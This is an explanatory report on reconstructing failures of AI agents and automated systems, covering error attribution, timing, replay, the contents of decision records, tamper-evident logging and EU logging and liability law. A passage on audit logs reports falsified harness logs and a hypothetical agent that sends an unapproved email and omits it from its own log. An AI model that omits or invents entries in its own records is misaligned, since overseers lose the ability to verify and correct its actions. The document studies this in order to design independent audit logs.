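Suppose a researcher recorded the version of the payment case in which the block sat in a queue, and the record had three steps. The fraud service receives the order, the model chooses to block it, and the processor freezes the account. The run counts as a failure because the money is gone. But every action was correct, so there is no wrong action to replace and no decisive error. An annotator following Zhang and colleagues' instructions would still have to name one agent and one step, and a tool that named the same correct step would be scored as accurate.

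Who&When Pro does not fill the gap, because *ReCast* lists its families of error as perception, reasoning, planning, action, verification and coordination, with none for delay. But its method of planting errors would suit delay well. A researcher could take a successful run with a real deadline, insert a pause at one step, and keep the result if the run then failed.

### Errors with times attached

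Logs from real work contain timestamps. *AgentLogs* (2026) is a collection of about 75.6 million log entries from 635,886 sessions, including failed ones, in which GitHub's cloud agents worked on public software projects. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) used part of this collection to test whether an agent that has just made an error is more likely to make another.

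They sent 209 sessions, with 9,381 recorded actions, for detailed review. They dropped any session in which an unresolved action or claim left a gap in the sequence, which left 86, and added 77 that they had reviewed earlier. In the combined 163 sessions they counted two kinds of error:

- An *action error* is an invalid action, or one that breaks a necessary precondition. There were 50.
- A *state error* is a factual claim about the project or its environment that evidence in the log contradicts. There were 111.

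One session contains both. The agent tried to open a script at the wrong address, although an earlier search had given the right one. About three minutes later it reported that a login step was missing from a set-up file, although it had already inspected the file and the step was there.

Each error's timestamp records, to the nearest second, when the agent produced the faulty output, even if the evidence against it appeared later. This is the right time for reconstructing the error, but a human supervisor could not have reacted until someone or something detected it. Elapsed time also includes periods when a session is idle. The 163 sessions average just over six days each, so a long gap before an error does not mean the agent spent it thinking. Neither category covers a valid action that came too slowly.

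Yan and colleagues fitted a model in which each error changes the expected rate of further errors for a few minutes. On 78 later sessions, it predicted when errors would occur better than a model that ignored past errors. The improvement averaged a factor of about 1.2 in likelihood for each of the 52 errors in those sessions. The evidence is weak, because only 23 of those errors followed another in the same session, and a smaller test set had shown no clear improvement in predicting timing. Errors can also cluster because a task is hard, without one causing the next. A second dataset didn't record the times of individual steps, so the researchers could only count decisions.

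### Agents against a running clock

Most tests of agents pause the environment while the model thinks. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three games that don't pause: crossing a busy road, steering a snake towards food, and cooking with a partner. The game advances each time the model has written a fixed number of tokens. If the model has not chosen an action by then, the game applies a default, such as continuing in the same direction. Counting tokens instead of seconds keeps the time pressure the same on any hardware.

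Each agent ran 32 times in each setting. An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 when it had 32,000 tokens per move and 0.05 when it had 4,000. In one game it planned a route for the snake while the snake kept moving, then followed the outdated plan into a wall. An agent limited to short reasoning responded in time, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder. Running a planner and a fast responder side by side worked better and still scored 0.58 under the greatest time pressure.

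*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to the timing test. Models played the same game tasks twice, once with the game paused during each response and once with it running. When the games were paused, GPT-6.1-sol, which takes about 19 seconds to respond, beat Jev, which takes about half a second, in five of six games. With the games running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. Because the tasks and instructions were the same, each model's drop from its paused score measures the effect of delay.

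A version of Jev that responded in a quarter of a second scored only 7.4, while the best of the 13 models tested scored 16.6, so speed alone was not enough.

Pan and colleagues also separate two durations that logs can easily confuse. If a model observes the game at *t*<sub>o</sub>, responds at *t*<sub>r</sub>, and its action takes effect at *t*<sub>a</sub>, then

- the *response latency* is *t*<sub>r</sub> − *t*<sub>o</sub>, and
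- the *action age* is *t*<sub>a</sub> − *t*<sub>o</sub>.

Only the action age includes any wait between the response and its effect. In one run of the snake game, turning left was safe when the model received the game state. The model took 824 milliseconds to respond, but the snake moves every 667 milliseconds, so it had moved down a square before it turned, and it hit an obstacle. The choice was out of date, like the AWS program's network plan. Programmers call this kind of fault *time of check to time of use*, because the program acts on a condition that has changed since the check.

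These results come from games and may not carry over to agents that handle payments or servers, where minutes often pass without any relevant change. Training may also narrow the gap. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) proposes starting agents in slow environments and gradually increasing the time pressure.

### What a replay has to freeze

A replay runs the recorded case again. It tests the original decision only if the model receives exactly what it received the first time, including the instructions, the conversation so far, anything stored in memory and the replies from tools. A web search repeated a month later may return different pages, so the investigator should supply the recorded reply. The model version, its settings and any date or time the software showed the model must also match. If the deadline mattered, the replay must also reproduce the delays.

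*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent cannot undo some actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, which makes repeated trials on the live system too dangerous. An investigator needs a copy of the system in which no email reaches a real recipient.

Sending a language model exactly the same request again may produce a different answer. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. One different word early in a response can lead to a different action. Setting the *temperature* to zero makes the software always pick the most probable token, but the output can still vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001,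 while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the order of the additions can depend on how busy the servers are. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the software picks.

Liao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and sensibly still averaged their results over three runs. Wang and colleagues used the same setting "to ensure deterministic inference", but it does not guarantee this for models that run on someone else's servers.

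### Changing one step

Replaying a run unaltered tests whether the failure recurs. To find the decisive error, the investigator has to change a step, and the recorded replies after that step may no longer apply. If an agent searched for the wrong company at step 6 and the investigator corrects the name, the record contains no results for the new search. Every later step has to be run again, in a working copy or a simulation of the environment.

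The result depends on what the investigator assumes about those later steps. Suppose an agent made unrelated mistakes at steps 4 and 9, either of which would have ruined the answer. Zhang and colleagues' definition assumes that the later steps are corrected too, so fixing step 4 rescues the run and step 4 is decisive. Liao and colleagues let the run continue naturally. If the agent then repeats its mistake at step 9, fixing either step alone still leaves the answer wrong, so by their definition the run has no decisive error. Similarly, neither cause of Halpern's forest fire passes the but-for test when each would have been enough to start the fire alone.

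When no single correction is enough, Wang and colleagues choose the step whose correction reduces the failure most. In one of their cases, agents had to find the missing character in a short program. At step 8 an agent returned incomplete definitions, at step 9 another passed them on unchecked, and at step 12 a third made up a solution from them. The method attributed the failure to step 12, which may be the best place for a repair. But Wang and colleagues say the earlier errors contributed too, so an investigator dividing liability would have to report all three.

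Instead of rerunning the altered runs, both groups used a language model to estimate what would have happened, which takes less computation but can be wrong. Oh and colleagues also avoid rerunning, but they compare how probable each recorded action is under the trained model and under an earlier version of it. If training made an action less probable, the method flags it as a possible deciding error. The method needs both versions of the model, which companies rarely release together, and its score does not show whether another action would have prevented the failure.

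Pan and colleagues' experiment suggests that rerunning failures is worth the effort. They had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failed games and write advice for it. Advice based only on the failure records left Jev's average score at 13.1, slightly below the original 13.5. In the full method, GPT-6.1-sol also tried out corrections from saved points in the games, and Jev tested the draft advice at live speed. This raised the average to 19.4 after one round. With only one of these two steps, the average was 14.1 or 13.1, depending on which was used. Corrections apparently had to work both in a paused game and at the speed Jev plays.

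### What replay can prove about one decision

A single replay can prove that an outcome is possible. If the unaltered case fails again, the recorded inputs are enough to produce the failure. If a corrected run succeeds, the failure was still avoidable at the corrected step. An unaltered replay that doesn't fail proves much less. Even after 30 such replays, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10 per cent, and the original run may have been one of the few that fail.

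An investigator can estimate how often a situation leads to failure by replaying it repeatedly. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the failure rate with the original step and *p*<sub>1</sub> the rate with the corrected step. But the investigator wants to know the chance that this run, which failed, would have succeeded with the corrected step. The two rates limit that chance without determining it. It is at least (*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>) / *p*<sub>0</sub>, or zero if that is negative, and at most (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) / *p*<sub>0</sub>, or one if that is greater than one.

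| Failure rate, original step | Failure rate, corrected step | Chance that the correction would have saved this run |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 60% | 10% | 83% to 100% |
| 60% | 40% | 33% to 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 0% to 67% |

In the second row, an investigator could tell a civil court that the error more probably than not made the difference. The third row does not support that conclusion, even though the correction clearly helps on average. In the last row, the correction has no average effect, but it might fix some runs and break as many others, so it could still have saved this one. The table treats the rates as exact. Rates estimated from 20 replays of each kind would give much looser limits, and all the limits depend on the replay reproducing the original conditions.

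Lateness can be easier to prove than a wrong choice. In the payment case, the investigator keeps the recorded decision to block and changes only when it arrives. The investigator doesn't need to rerun the fraud model, because its answer is in the log, and the processor's records show that the money left at 14:00:10. This works only if no later action depended on the result. If an agent observes the result and acts again, acting earlier would change what it observes, so the investigator has to rerun every step that follows.

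## What a decision record must contain

Few real logs are as convenient as the two in the payment case. The table below shows what the companies would have to store about the decision in the version of the case where the block waited in the processor's queue.

| Field | Sample entry | What an investigator learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Transfer 8841; trace 7f3a; record 90,417 from the fraud service | Which other records belong with this one, and whether any are missing |
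| Times | Details received 14:00:00.9; choice made 14:00:01.1; command sent 14:00:01.2; vendor's clock, within 0.05 s of UTC | Where the time went, and how far to trust the order of events |
| Inputs | Device never seen before (data 0.1 s old); payee's account opened today (data 40 s old) | Whether the choice was sound on the information at the time |
| Versions | Model 4.2; rule set 118; settings file c9e1 | Which software to replay or repair |
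| Options | Approve, hold for review or block; estimated fraud risk 91% | Whether the system could have chosen something better |
| Choice | Block transfer 8841 and freeze the account | What the system decided |
| Authority | Bank policy F-12, version 3, permits a freeze above 80% risk without human approval | Whether the system was allowed to do it |
| Expiry | Decide again if the block has not taken effect by 14:00:31 | How long anyone could rely on the choice |
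| State checked | Customer record, version 311 | Whether the facts changed before the action took effect |
| Effect | Processor received the block at 14:00:01.3 and applied it at 14:00:14.0; the money left at 14:00:10.0; processor's clock, within 0.05 s of UTC | Whether the action worked, and whether it was in time |

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a standard format with many of the same fields. Its main time fields record when the system made the decision and how many milliseconds that took. It has no standard field for clock error or for when the action took effect. In the payment case, a company could fill in the format correctly and still leave out the 12.8 seconds that mattered, because the record would show only a sound decision that took 0.2 seconds.

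A decision record needs to include the age of each input. Solozobov's format stores only the age of the oldest one, so an investigator who read "40 seconds" could not tell whether it applied to the device or to the payee's account. *ClinGuard* (2026), a design for software that coordinates medical care, stores the time of the information an agent saw and a *hash* of it. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from data, and it changes if the data changes. An investigator can use it to check that a saved copy is genuine, but not to recover a deleted copy.

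Software that scores its options explicitly can easily list them in the record. In Temel's (2026) simulation in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, a warehouse robot also logged what would have changed its choice. It stopped for a worker 1.5 metres away and recorded that it would have slowed down instead if the distance had been 2 metres or more. But Solozobov points out that a neural network keeps no list of the alternatives it weighed. For such a system, the options field should hold only those that the surrounding software compared.

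*Brain API* (2026) compares a full decision record with an ordinary access-control log, which holds one request and one verdict. An auditor could answer all six questions from the record and two from the log. The comparison favours the record, because the designers chose the questions and two of them were about alternatives, which the log never receives. It still shows which questions an auditor cannot answer from a simple log.

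An entry for authority should specify exactly what the approval covers. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation under a user's account, but the server that issues approvals had no approval for that recipient and attachment, so the email broke the firm's policy.

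The sample record has an expiry time and a version number because authority and facts can both go out of date. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives an agent only the powers that everyone above it in the chain of delegation also holds, and removes any that have expired. Unlike the program in the AWS outage, the system carrying out the action should compare the version number with the current one when it acts, and log both.

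The last field has to come from wherever the effect happens, here the processor. Solozobov's format seals a record as soon as the software writes it, so a confirmation that arrives later goes into a second record that cites the first.

### One time stamp, three histories

An ordinary log of the payment case might contain one line: "14:00:14.0, transfer 8841, account frozen, suspected fraud." That line would be accurate in all three histories of the case, even though the fuller records would differ.

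| Record | Wrong decision | Late action | Stale decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs at 14:00:01.1 | New device; payee's account opened that day | New device; payee's account opened that day | Familiar device; payee's account six years old |
| First choice | Approve | Block | Approve |
| Customer record when the system chose | Version 311 | Version 311 | Version 311 |
| Customer record when the money left | Version 311 | Version 311 | Version 312 |
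| Source of the freeze at 14:00:14.0 | A second check, at 14:00:13 | The first choice, sent at 14:00:01.2 | The customer's report, at 14:00:06 |

A competent fraud analyst would block a transfer from a new device to a new account, so by that standard the choice in the first column was wrong. The choice in the second column was right, but the processor's times show that the block sat in its queue until after the deadline. In the third column, approval was reasonable, but the processor released the money on an approval based on version 311, and version 312 contains the customer's report of a stolen password.

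The third history contains a second decision, to freeze the account after the customer's report. The freeze took 8 seconds and finished 4 seconds after the money left, so it may have been a late action. The investigator would need a separate record for this decision.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, examines a log that records only what happened, when, and whether the system permitted it. An investigator can't tell from such a log whether the permission was still valid at that moment or whether a person could have intervened. Where human intervention is part of the design, a record should therefore include who had the power to stop the action and how long they had to use it. Janssen has planned an experiment to compare the findings experts reach from three kinds of record, but has not reported results.

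### Recording that nothing happened

If the fraud service logs nothing for five minutes, there may have been no transfers, the service may have deferred a decision until it had more information, or it may have crashed. An investigator can't judge a failure to act without knowing which of these happened.

A *heartbeat* is a short message that a system logs at regular intervals while it is running. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a component that signs an AI agent's requests to outside services, logs the requests it refuses, and sends signed heartbeats. An administrator can still switch the component off, but the missing heartbeats will show that it was off.

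The interval between heartbeats has to suit the deadline. If the fraud service sent a heartbeat every 10 seconds, it could fail and recover between two of them while the payment went out. Each heartbeat should also include the number of the latest record and the time of the last input the service processed. Otherwise a background program could keep sending heartbeats while the fraud model was stuck.

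A decision to wait needs its own record, with the reason, the time of the next check and the latest safe time to act. For the overheating reactor, the entry could be "wait for the second sensor until 50 seconds, then vent by 60". If the sensor then failed, the investigator could check whether the controller had met the 60-second limit. Tallam's design treats pausing, deferring and passing a decision to a person as separate outcomes, alongside allowing and refusing.

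*Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (2026) argues that a missing entry is more serious for an agent than for ordinary software. If an agent has changed something and no record ties the change to the agent, its operator may be unable to justify the action or undo it safely.

Temel measures gaps with a figure called *temporal continuity*:

temporal continuity = 1 − (total length of gaps ÷ length of the period)

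A one-hour log with a single gap of 36 seconds is 99 per cent complete. If the payment under investigation falls in that gap, the investigator has no record of the decision, so the position of each gap matters more than the total length. Gaps are easy to recognise in the log of Temel's robot because it made ten decisions a second. A fraud service doesn't make decisions at a fixed rate, so an investigator can measure its gaps only by the time between heartbeats, which are entries logged at regular intervals.

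Numbering records in sequence also helps reveal missing ones. If record 90,419 comes straight after 90,416, two are missing. A later heartbeat that gives the latest record number can reveal records missing from the end of a log, which numbering alone can't.

### Measuring how complete a record is

Nian and colleagues define two measures of how well a log records an agent's actions. *Action coverage* is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. *Record fidelity* is the share of necessary fields that the log preserves, averaged over those logged actions.

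Suppose an agent takes ten relevant actions and the log contains eight. Each action needs five fields, but four of the entries have all five and the other four have two. Coverage is 80 per cent, and fidelity is (4 × 100 + 4 × 40) ÷ 8 = 70 per cent.

A log can have perfect coverage and almost no fidelity if it records every tool call but none of the details. Both measures also depend on a list of the actions that really took place, which the log can't supply. Fidelity counts every field equally, so a log that records four of five fields correctly but always omits the time of effect scores 80 per cent, even though nobody could use it to prove that an action was late.

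In Temel's measure, a decision passes only if the log holds the action, the alternatives and the reason for the choice. Temel reports that 98.1 per cent of 500 simulated decisions passed, but also that 23 failed, which would make the figure 95.4 per cent. Both figures depend heavily on the failure rates that Temel built into the simulation.

Nian and colleagues propose measuring missing stages of a run, such as a retry or an approval, by *gap burden*, the number of steps or amount of time the record leaves out. If a record covers nine stages out of ten, the missing stage could still be one step long or a thousand. They concede that their measures can't distinguish a stage that never happened from one that nobody recorded, and suggest logging the start and end of each stage.

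They scanned the code of six open-source agent projects but did not report coverage or fidelity for any agent in use. The scans produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Nearly two-thirds involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They argue that software with such weaknesses is unlikely to keep trustworthy records, which is plausible but indirect. The total may also include many false alarms. When they scanned the agent platform OpenClaw with a later version of the same tool, automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as probably false, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide powers.

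### What agent systems record now

Solozobov compared more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions and found none that covered the model, the rules, the links to other systems and human overrides together. The closest, used by the program Open Policy Agent, stores the request, the result and the policy version, but has no place for model details or human overrides.

Draft standards leave gaps too. Zhao examined a September 2026 draft on AI agent identity from the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet. The draft lists seven fields as the minimum for an audit record. One is the action the agent requested, but the list leaves out the action's details, so an investigator with only those fields would know that an agent had sent an email but not to whom.

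Auditability is one of ten principles for managing agents in the guidance that followed Singapore's May 2026 meeting of researchers, AI companies and government institutes from several countries on AI safety. Authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, during a run and afterwards. Under the guidance, developers should log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. Companies that deploy agents should protect the logs, and whoever coordinates several agents should keep their records consistent with one another.

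That covers much of the sample record, but the list of items for developers to log omits clock error, expiry times and the version of the facts that the agent checked. A developer could therefore log everything on the list and still be unable to show that a decision was stale.

### Joining records across companies

A shared *trace identifier* lets an investigator find every record of one transaction. The bank creates the identifier, a random number, when the order arrives and sends it with each request. The fraud vendor and the processor store it with their records and pass it on. A web standard called Trace Context defines the format, so the companies don't have to use the same logging product.

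OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for monitoring software, builds on this. It divides a transaction into *spans*, each with a start time, an end time and usually the identifier of the span that called it. In the payment case, one span for the processor's queue and another for the freeze would show how much of the 12.8 seconds each took. Spans have no standard field for clock error, so the companies would have to add one.

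OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI add standard names for details such as the model, the tool it called and the number of tokens it used. At least until 2025, they left out prompts and responses unless the operator chose to store them, so an investigator with the default data could see how long the model took but not what instructions it had received. Solozobov adds that OpenTelemetry does not capture the reasons for a decision or the alternatives to it.

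The chain breaks wherever one company drops the identifier. In Zhao's case, one email had no identifier and the approval server had lost its log for that hour, so nobody could tell whether a person had approved the email. Zhao classes the email as undecidable rather than as a violation, because someone may have approved it. Companies sometimes start a new trace at their own boundary because they don't trust outside identifiers, and they then need to store the old identifier next to the new one. If the processor releases 500 payments in a batch, its batch record has to link to all 500 traces.

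### Showing that nobody changed the record

In a *hash chain*, software computes each record's fingerprint from the record and the previous fingerprint. If *r*<sub>n</sub> is record *n* and *H* is the hash function, the fingerprint is

*h*<sub>n</sub> = *H*(*r*<sub>n</sub>, *h*<sub>n−1</sub>).

If someone changes record 50, its fingerprint no longer matches, and recomputing that fingerprint breaks the link to record 51. But whoever controls the whole log can change record 50 and recompute its fingerprint and every later one.

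To prevent this, someone outside has to hold a recent fingerprint. In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed a time-stamping service that receives only a document's fingerprint, which keeps the document private. Their service links each certificate to earlier ones, so even the service would find it hard to insert a backdated certificate. RFC 3161, an internet specification from 2001, describes a simpler service that signs the fingerprint together with the time and can include the time's accuracy. Anyone who relies on this simpler service has to trust its clock and signing key.

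*Agent Authenticator* spreads the trust across more parties. It attaches the latest fingerprint to every request it signs, so each outside service the agent contacts holds a copy. It also periodically registers fingerprints with an outside transparency service.

A time stamp shows that a record existed by a certain moment, not when the software wrote it. If the fraud vendor obtains one stamp each midnight, its staff have ten hours after the theft to rewrite the afternoon's log and build a new chain. With a stamp every minute, they have at most a minute. Nian and colleagues note that signing an old log doesn't help, because somebody may have changed it before the signature.

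These methods also can't show that a record was true or complete when the software wrote it. If the vendor logs the block as sent at 14:00:01.2 but it went out at 14:00:11.2, the chain will preserve the false time.

An agent's log usually comes from its *harness*, the software that runs the agent. *Hearsay* (2026) examines whether an auditor can trust that log. According to Zhao, researchers falsified records 28 times by omitting or inventing information. A hash chain over the harness's log revealed none of the changes, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28.

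The outside log works because a harness has to call the model, so a separate process can record every request and reply. If an entry appears only in the outside log, the harness omitted it, and if it appears only in the harness's log, the harness invented or altered it. The outside log still contains much that the agent wrote, which may be false. *Agent Authenticator* has a similar limitation for actions that need no credentials, such as editing a local file, and its records label these as reported by the agent's own software.

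Zhao, who also co-wrote Nian and colleagues' paper, proves that a protected log can't replace a second source. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails and one unapproved email, and leaves the unapproved one out of its log. The log is then identical to the one it would have written after sending only the approved emails, so no analysis of the log can distinguish the two cases, however strong the log's signatures are. A mail gateway that the agent can't bypass would show the unapproved email.

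Disproving a claim about a system is easier than supporting it. One late block with reliably recorded times disproves a vendor's claim that its blocks always arrive within a second. To support the claim, an auditor would need evidence that no block was missing from the records.

### Delay, storage and privacy

Writing a record takes time. Nian and colleagues report testing a checkpoint that examines each of an agent's tool calls before the call runs and writes a signed, chained record. Across 1,000 calls, the checkpoint added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds in 99 per cent of cases. It also wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. Members of the same team built the checkpoint, and nobody outside the team appears to have repeated the tests.

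That 23-millisecond delay is negligible for a language model that takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, but it is nearly a quarter of the time available to a machine that has to stop within 100 milliseconds. Such a machine can act first and write the record afterwards, but a crash may then destroy the last few records, which an investigator needs most.

Storage is a bigger problem for systems that decide constantly. Temel estimates that a robot making ten decisions a second would record 2 to 5 kilobytes for each one. A fleet of 100,000 such robots would produce more than 30 petabytes (30 million gigabytes) in six months. Temel expects compression to reduce this to between 2 and 5 petabytes but has not tested that at full scale.

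*Sampling* keeps full records of only some decisions. If a company samples 1 per cent of decisions at random, the decision behind a given accident has a 1 in 100 chance of having a full record. If an accident involved three decisions, each sampled separately, the chance of having all three records is one in a million. Sampling whole traces raises that chance to 1 in 100.

Solozobov's format bases the level of detail on risk, with full records for high-stakes decisions and only the essentials for routine ones. But if the system rates its own decisions, this approach fails for the errors that matter most. A fraud model that classifies a theft as an ordinary transfer will rate it as low risk, so the company will record the decision and its time but not the inputs that would show the decision was wrong.

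*Tiered retention* keeps everything for a while and then discards detail. Temel suggests keeping full records of all decisions for 24 hours, then keeping full records only of flagged decisions and summaries of the rest. This suits incidents that people notice at once, such as a robot hitting someone. In the Medicare portal incident, discovery took at least 44 days, and by then only summaries would have remained.

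*Trigger-based capture* works like a car's crash recorder, which continually overwrites its memory and saves the last few seconds when it detects an impact. This method stores very little, but it depends on the system detecting that something has gone wrong, so it saves no record when the system misses a fraud. A bank could use a customer's complaint as the trigger, but it would have to keep the temporary data for as long as customers usually take to complain.

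Detailed records also hold sensitive data, which makes them a target for thieves. Solozobov recommends storing personal details as hashes, but a plain hash of a short number is easy to reverse. A British bank account number has eight digits, so an attacker can hash all 100 million possibilities on an ordinary computer and look for a match. Mixing a key into the hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Another method is to encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy the key when the data must be deleted. The hash chain remains intact, but nobody can check the inputs any more.

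The fields for timing and versions raise fewer of these difficulties, because they are small and contain little personal data. If they took 200 bytes per decision, Temel's robot would produce about 170 megabytes of them a day, or 4 to 10 per cent of its full records. A company could keep them for every decision. An investigator of an old case could then measure each delay and find out whether the system had acted on an outdated version of the facts. They could judge the choice itself only if the inputs had also survived.

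## What the law requires to be logged, kept and disclosed

Storing the times and software versions for every decision costs little, but the law requires few companies to do it. The broadest logging law is the European Union's AI Act, which lets companies decide most of what they record. Vehicle rules are more exact about time but cover fewer events. Liability law rarely specifies what a company must log, but a company may have to pay compensation because a log is missing.

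### The EU AI Act

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and major changes, and must let the provider and the deployer monitor the system in use. The *provider* develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer* uses it. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, so the provider has to work that out from its risk assessment and the system's purpose.

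The law lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. *prEN 18229-1*, a draft logging standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines "operational use" as a continuous period during which the system is active. A railway station could therefore log a single use from 06:00 to 23:00, and those two times would not show that an alert had reached the guards 40 seconds late.

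Article 12 sets no time resolution or clock accuracy and does not require logs to record when an output took effect. A provider could comply and still be unable to show whether a decision was wrong or an action late. An investigator could argue that the times needed to detect a delay were relevant events, but only if the provider's own risk assessment had identified delay as a danger.

The duty also does not apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

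Many automated decisions will remain outside Article 12 even then. The Act's high-risk category for credit assessment excludes fraud detection, so Article 12 would probably not apply to the bank's fraud model in the payment case. Cars are covered by separate approval rules, which EU legislators may later amend to include similar duties. The AWS program that applied an old network plan followed fixed rules, and the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs.

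Articles 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. A regulator may demand the logs from the provider. Article 86 may entitle someone harmed by a decision to an explanation of the system's role in it, but the Act gives that person no general right to see the logs.

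Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious injuries, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If this rule had applied to the Australian Medicare portal incident, the weeks before its discovery would not have counted, and the provider would have had to notify within 15 days of discovery. The actual notification took between 10 and 40 days.

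The article also protects evidence. The provider must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who replaces a faulty model before the authorities are informed could breach this rule.

### What the draft standards add

Companies can follow technical standards to show that they comply with the Act. If the EU formally cites a standard, authorities assume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal requirements (a *presumption of conformity*). Two logging standards are in preparation, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and a European draft from CEN that builds on it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international text had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment. According to their catalogue entries, they are due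 to be published in mid-2027, about six months before the first duties for high-risk systems begin.

The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 contains the most direct rule on time. It recommends a time stamp on log entries about events and requires each stamp to have an accuracy and precision "as appropriate" for the event and the system's purpose (ISO/IEC, 2025). The order of entries should match the order of events where technically feasible. ISO uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so a company could leave out a time stamp if it had a good reason.

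The draft also requires providers to explain and justify the accuracy of any time stamps they use. This could matter more than the recommendation itself, because a company whose product had to act within 100 milliseconds would struggle to justify stamps in whole seconds. After an accident, an investigator could compare the justification with that deadline. Unlike the clock rules for trading and power grids, the draft sets no minimum accuracy.

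*EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, says the draft requires logs to include the failed operation, retry attempts, fallback mechanisms and recovery steps when something goes wrong. Logged retries would have helped the engineers who investigated the AWS outage. But VDE lists no requirement to record the time of a choice separately from the time it took effect.

CEN's draft covers failures to act, because it defines an event to include an expected change that does not happen. If a safety controller should have closed a valve and did not, that omission can be an event to log. The draft also requires companies to keep logs longer when harm is irreversible, until someone can identify and attribute the harm.

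The same draft defines traceability narrowly, requiring only that the logs allow an authority or provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Suppose a medical monitor usually raises an alarm within 2 seconds but takes 30 when many patients need attention at once. It could be running the marketed version for its intended purpose the whole time, so its logs could meet this requirement without explaining the delay.

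*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even complete logs of inputs, outputs and time stamps are not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. In the case of the late alarm, a log may show when the alarm sounded but not whether a nurse saw it, knew she had to respond, or had the authority to stop treatment.

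### How a missing log can decide a liability case

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault. It replaces a 1985 directive and treats software as a product. The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. The customer who lost £8,000 in the payment case therefore could not use it, even in an EU country.

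The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, with protection for trade secrets. Chambers' *Defective by Design* lists three situations in which the court presumes that a product was defective:

- The defendant refuses to disclose relevant evidence.
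- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the type of harm suffered.
- The damage comes from an obvious malfunction during normal use.

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. For complex products, if proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant need only show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, and the court then presumes them.

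Suppose a hospital pump made in 2029 keeps giving a sedative for 40 seconds after a patient's breathing slows, and the patient suffers brain damage. The pump's software may have misread the breathing signal, which would be a wrong decision. Or it may have ordered a stop at once, but the wireless link delivered the order late. The table shows how what happened to the log could affect the patient's claim against the manufacturer.

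| What happened to the log | Likely effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer has it but refuses to disclose it | The court presumes a defect |
| The law required the pump to log its operation, but it had no means to do so | The court presumes a defect, because the directive's preamble counts this as a breach of safety requirements |
| The manufacturer lawfully deleted it after six months | No automatic presumption, but the patient can rely on the rule for complex products |
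| It exists but omits when the stop order took effect | No automatic presumption, but the patient can use the rest of the log to show that a defect is likely |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, but it would usually need the log to do so. If the pump worked correctly and a nurse overrode the stop, a manufacturer without records could lose a case it should win.

The rule on lawful deletion could let a manufacturer that keeps logs for only six months delete the evidence before the patient has found a lawyer. Under the directive, a claimant has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Claims generally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for some injuries that take a long time to appear. Germany's road traffic law handles this better for data on who was in control of a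 highly automated car. It requires deletion after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident.

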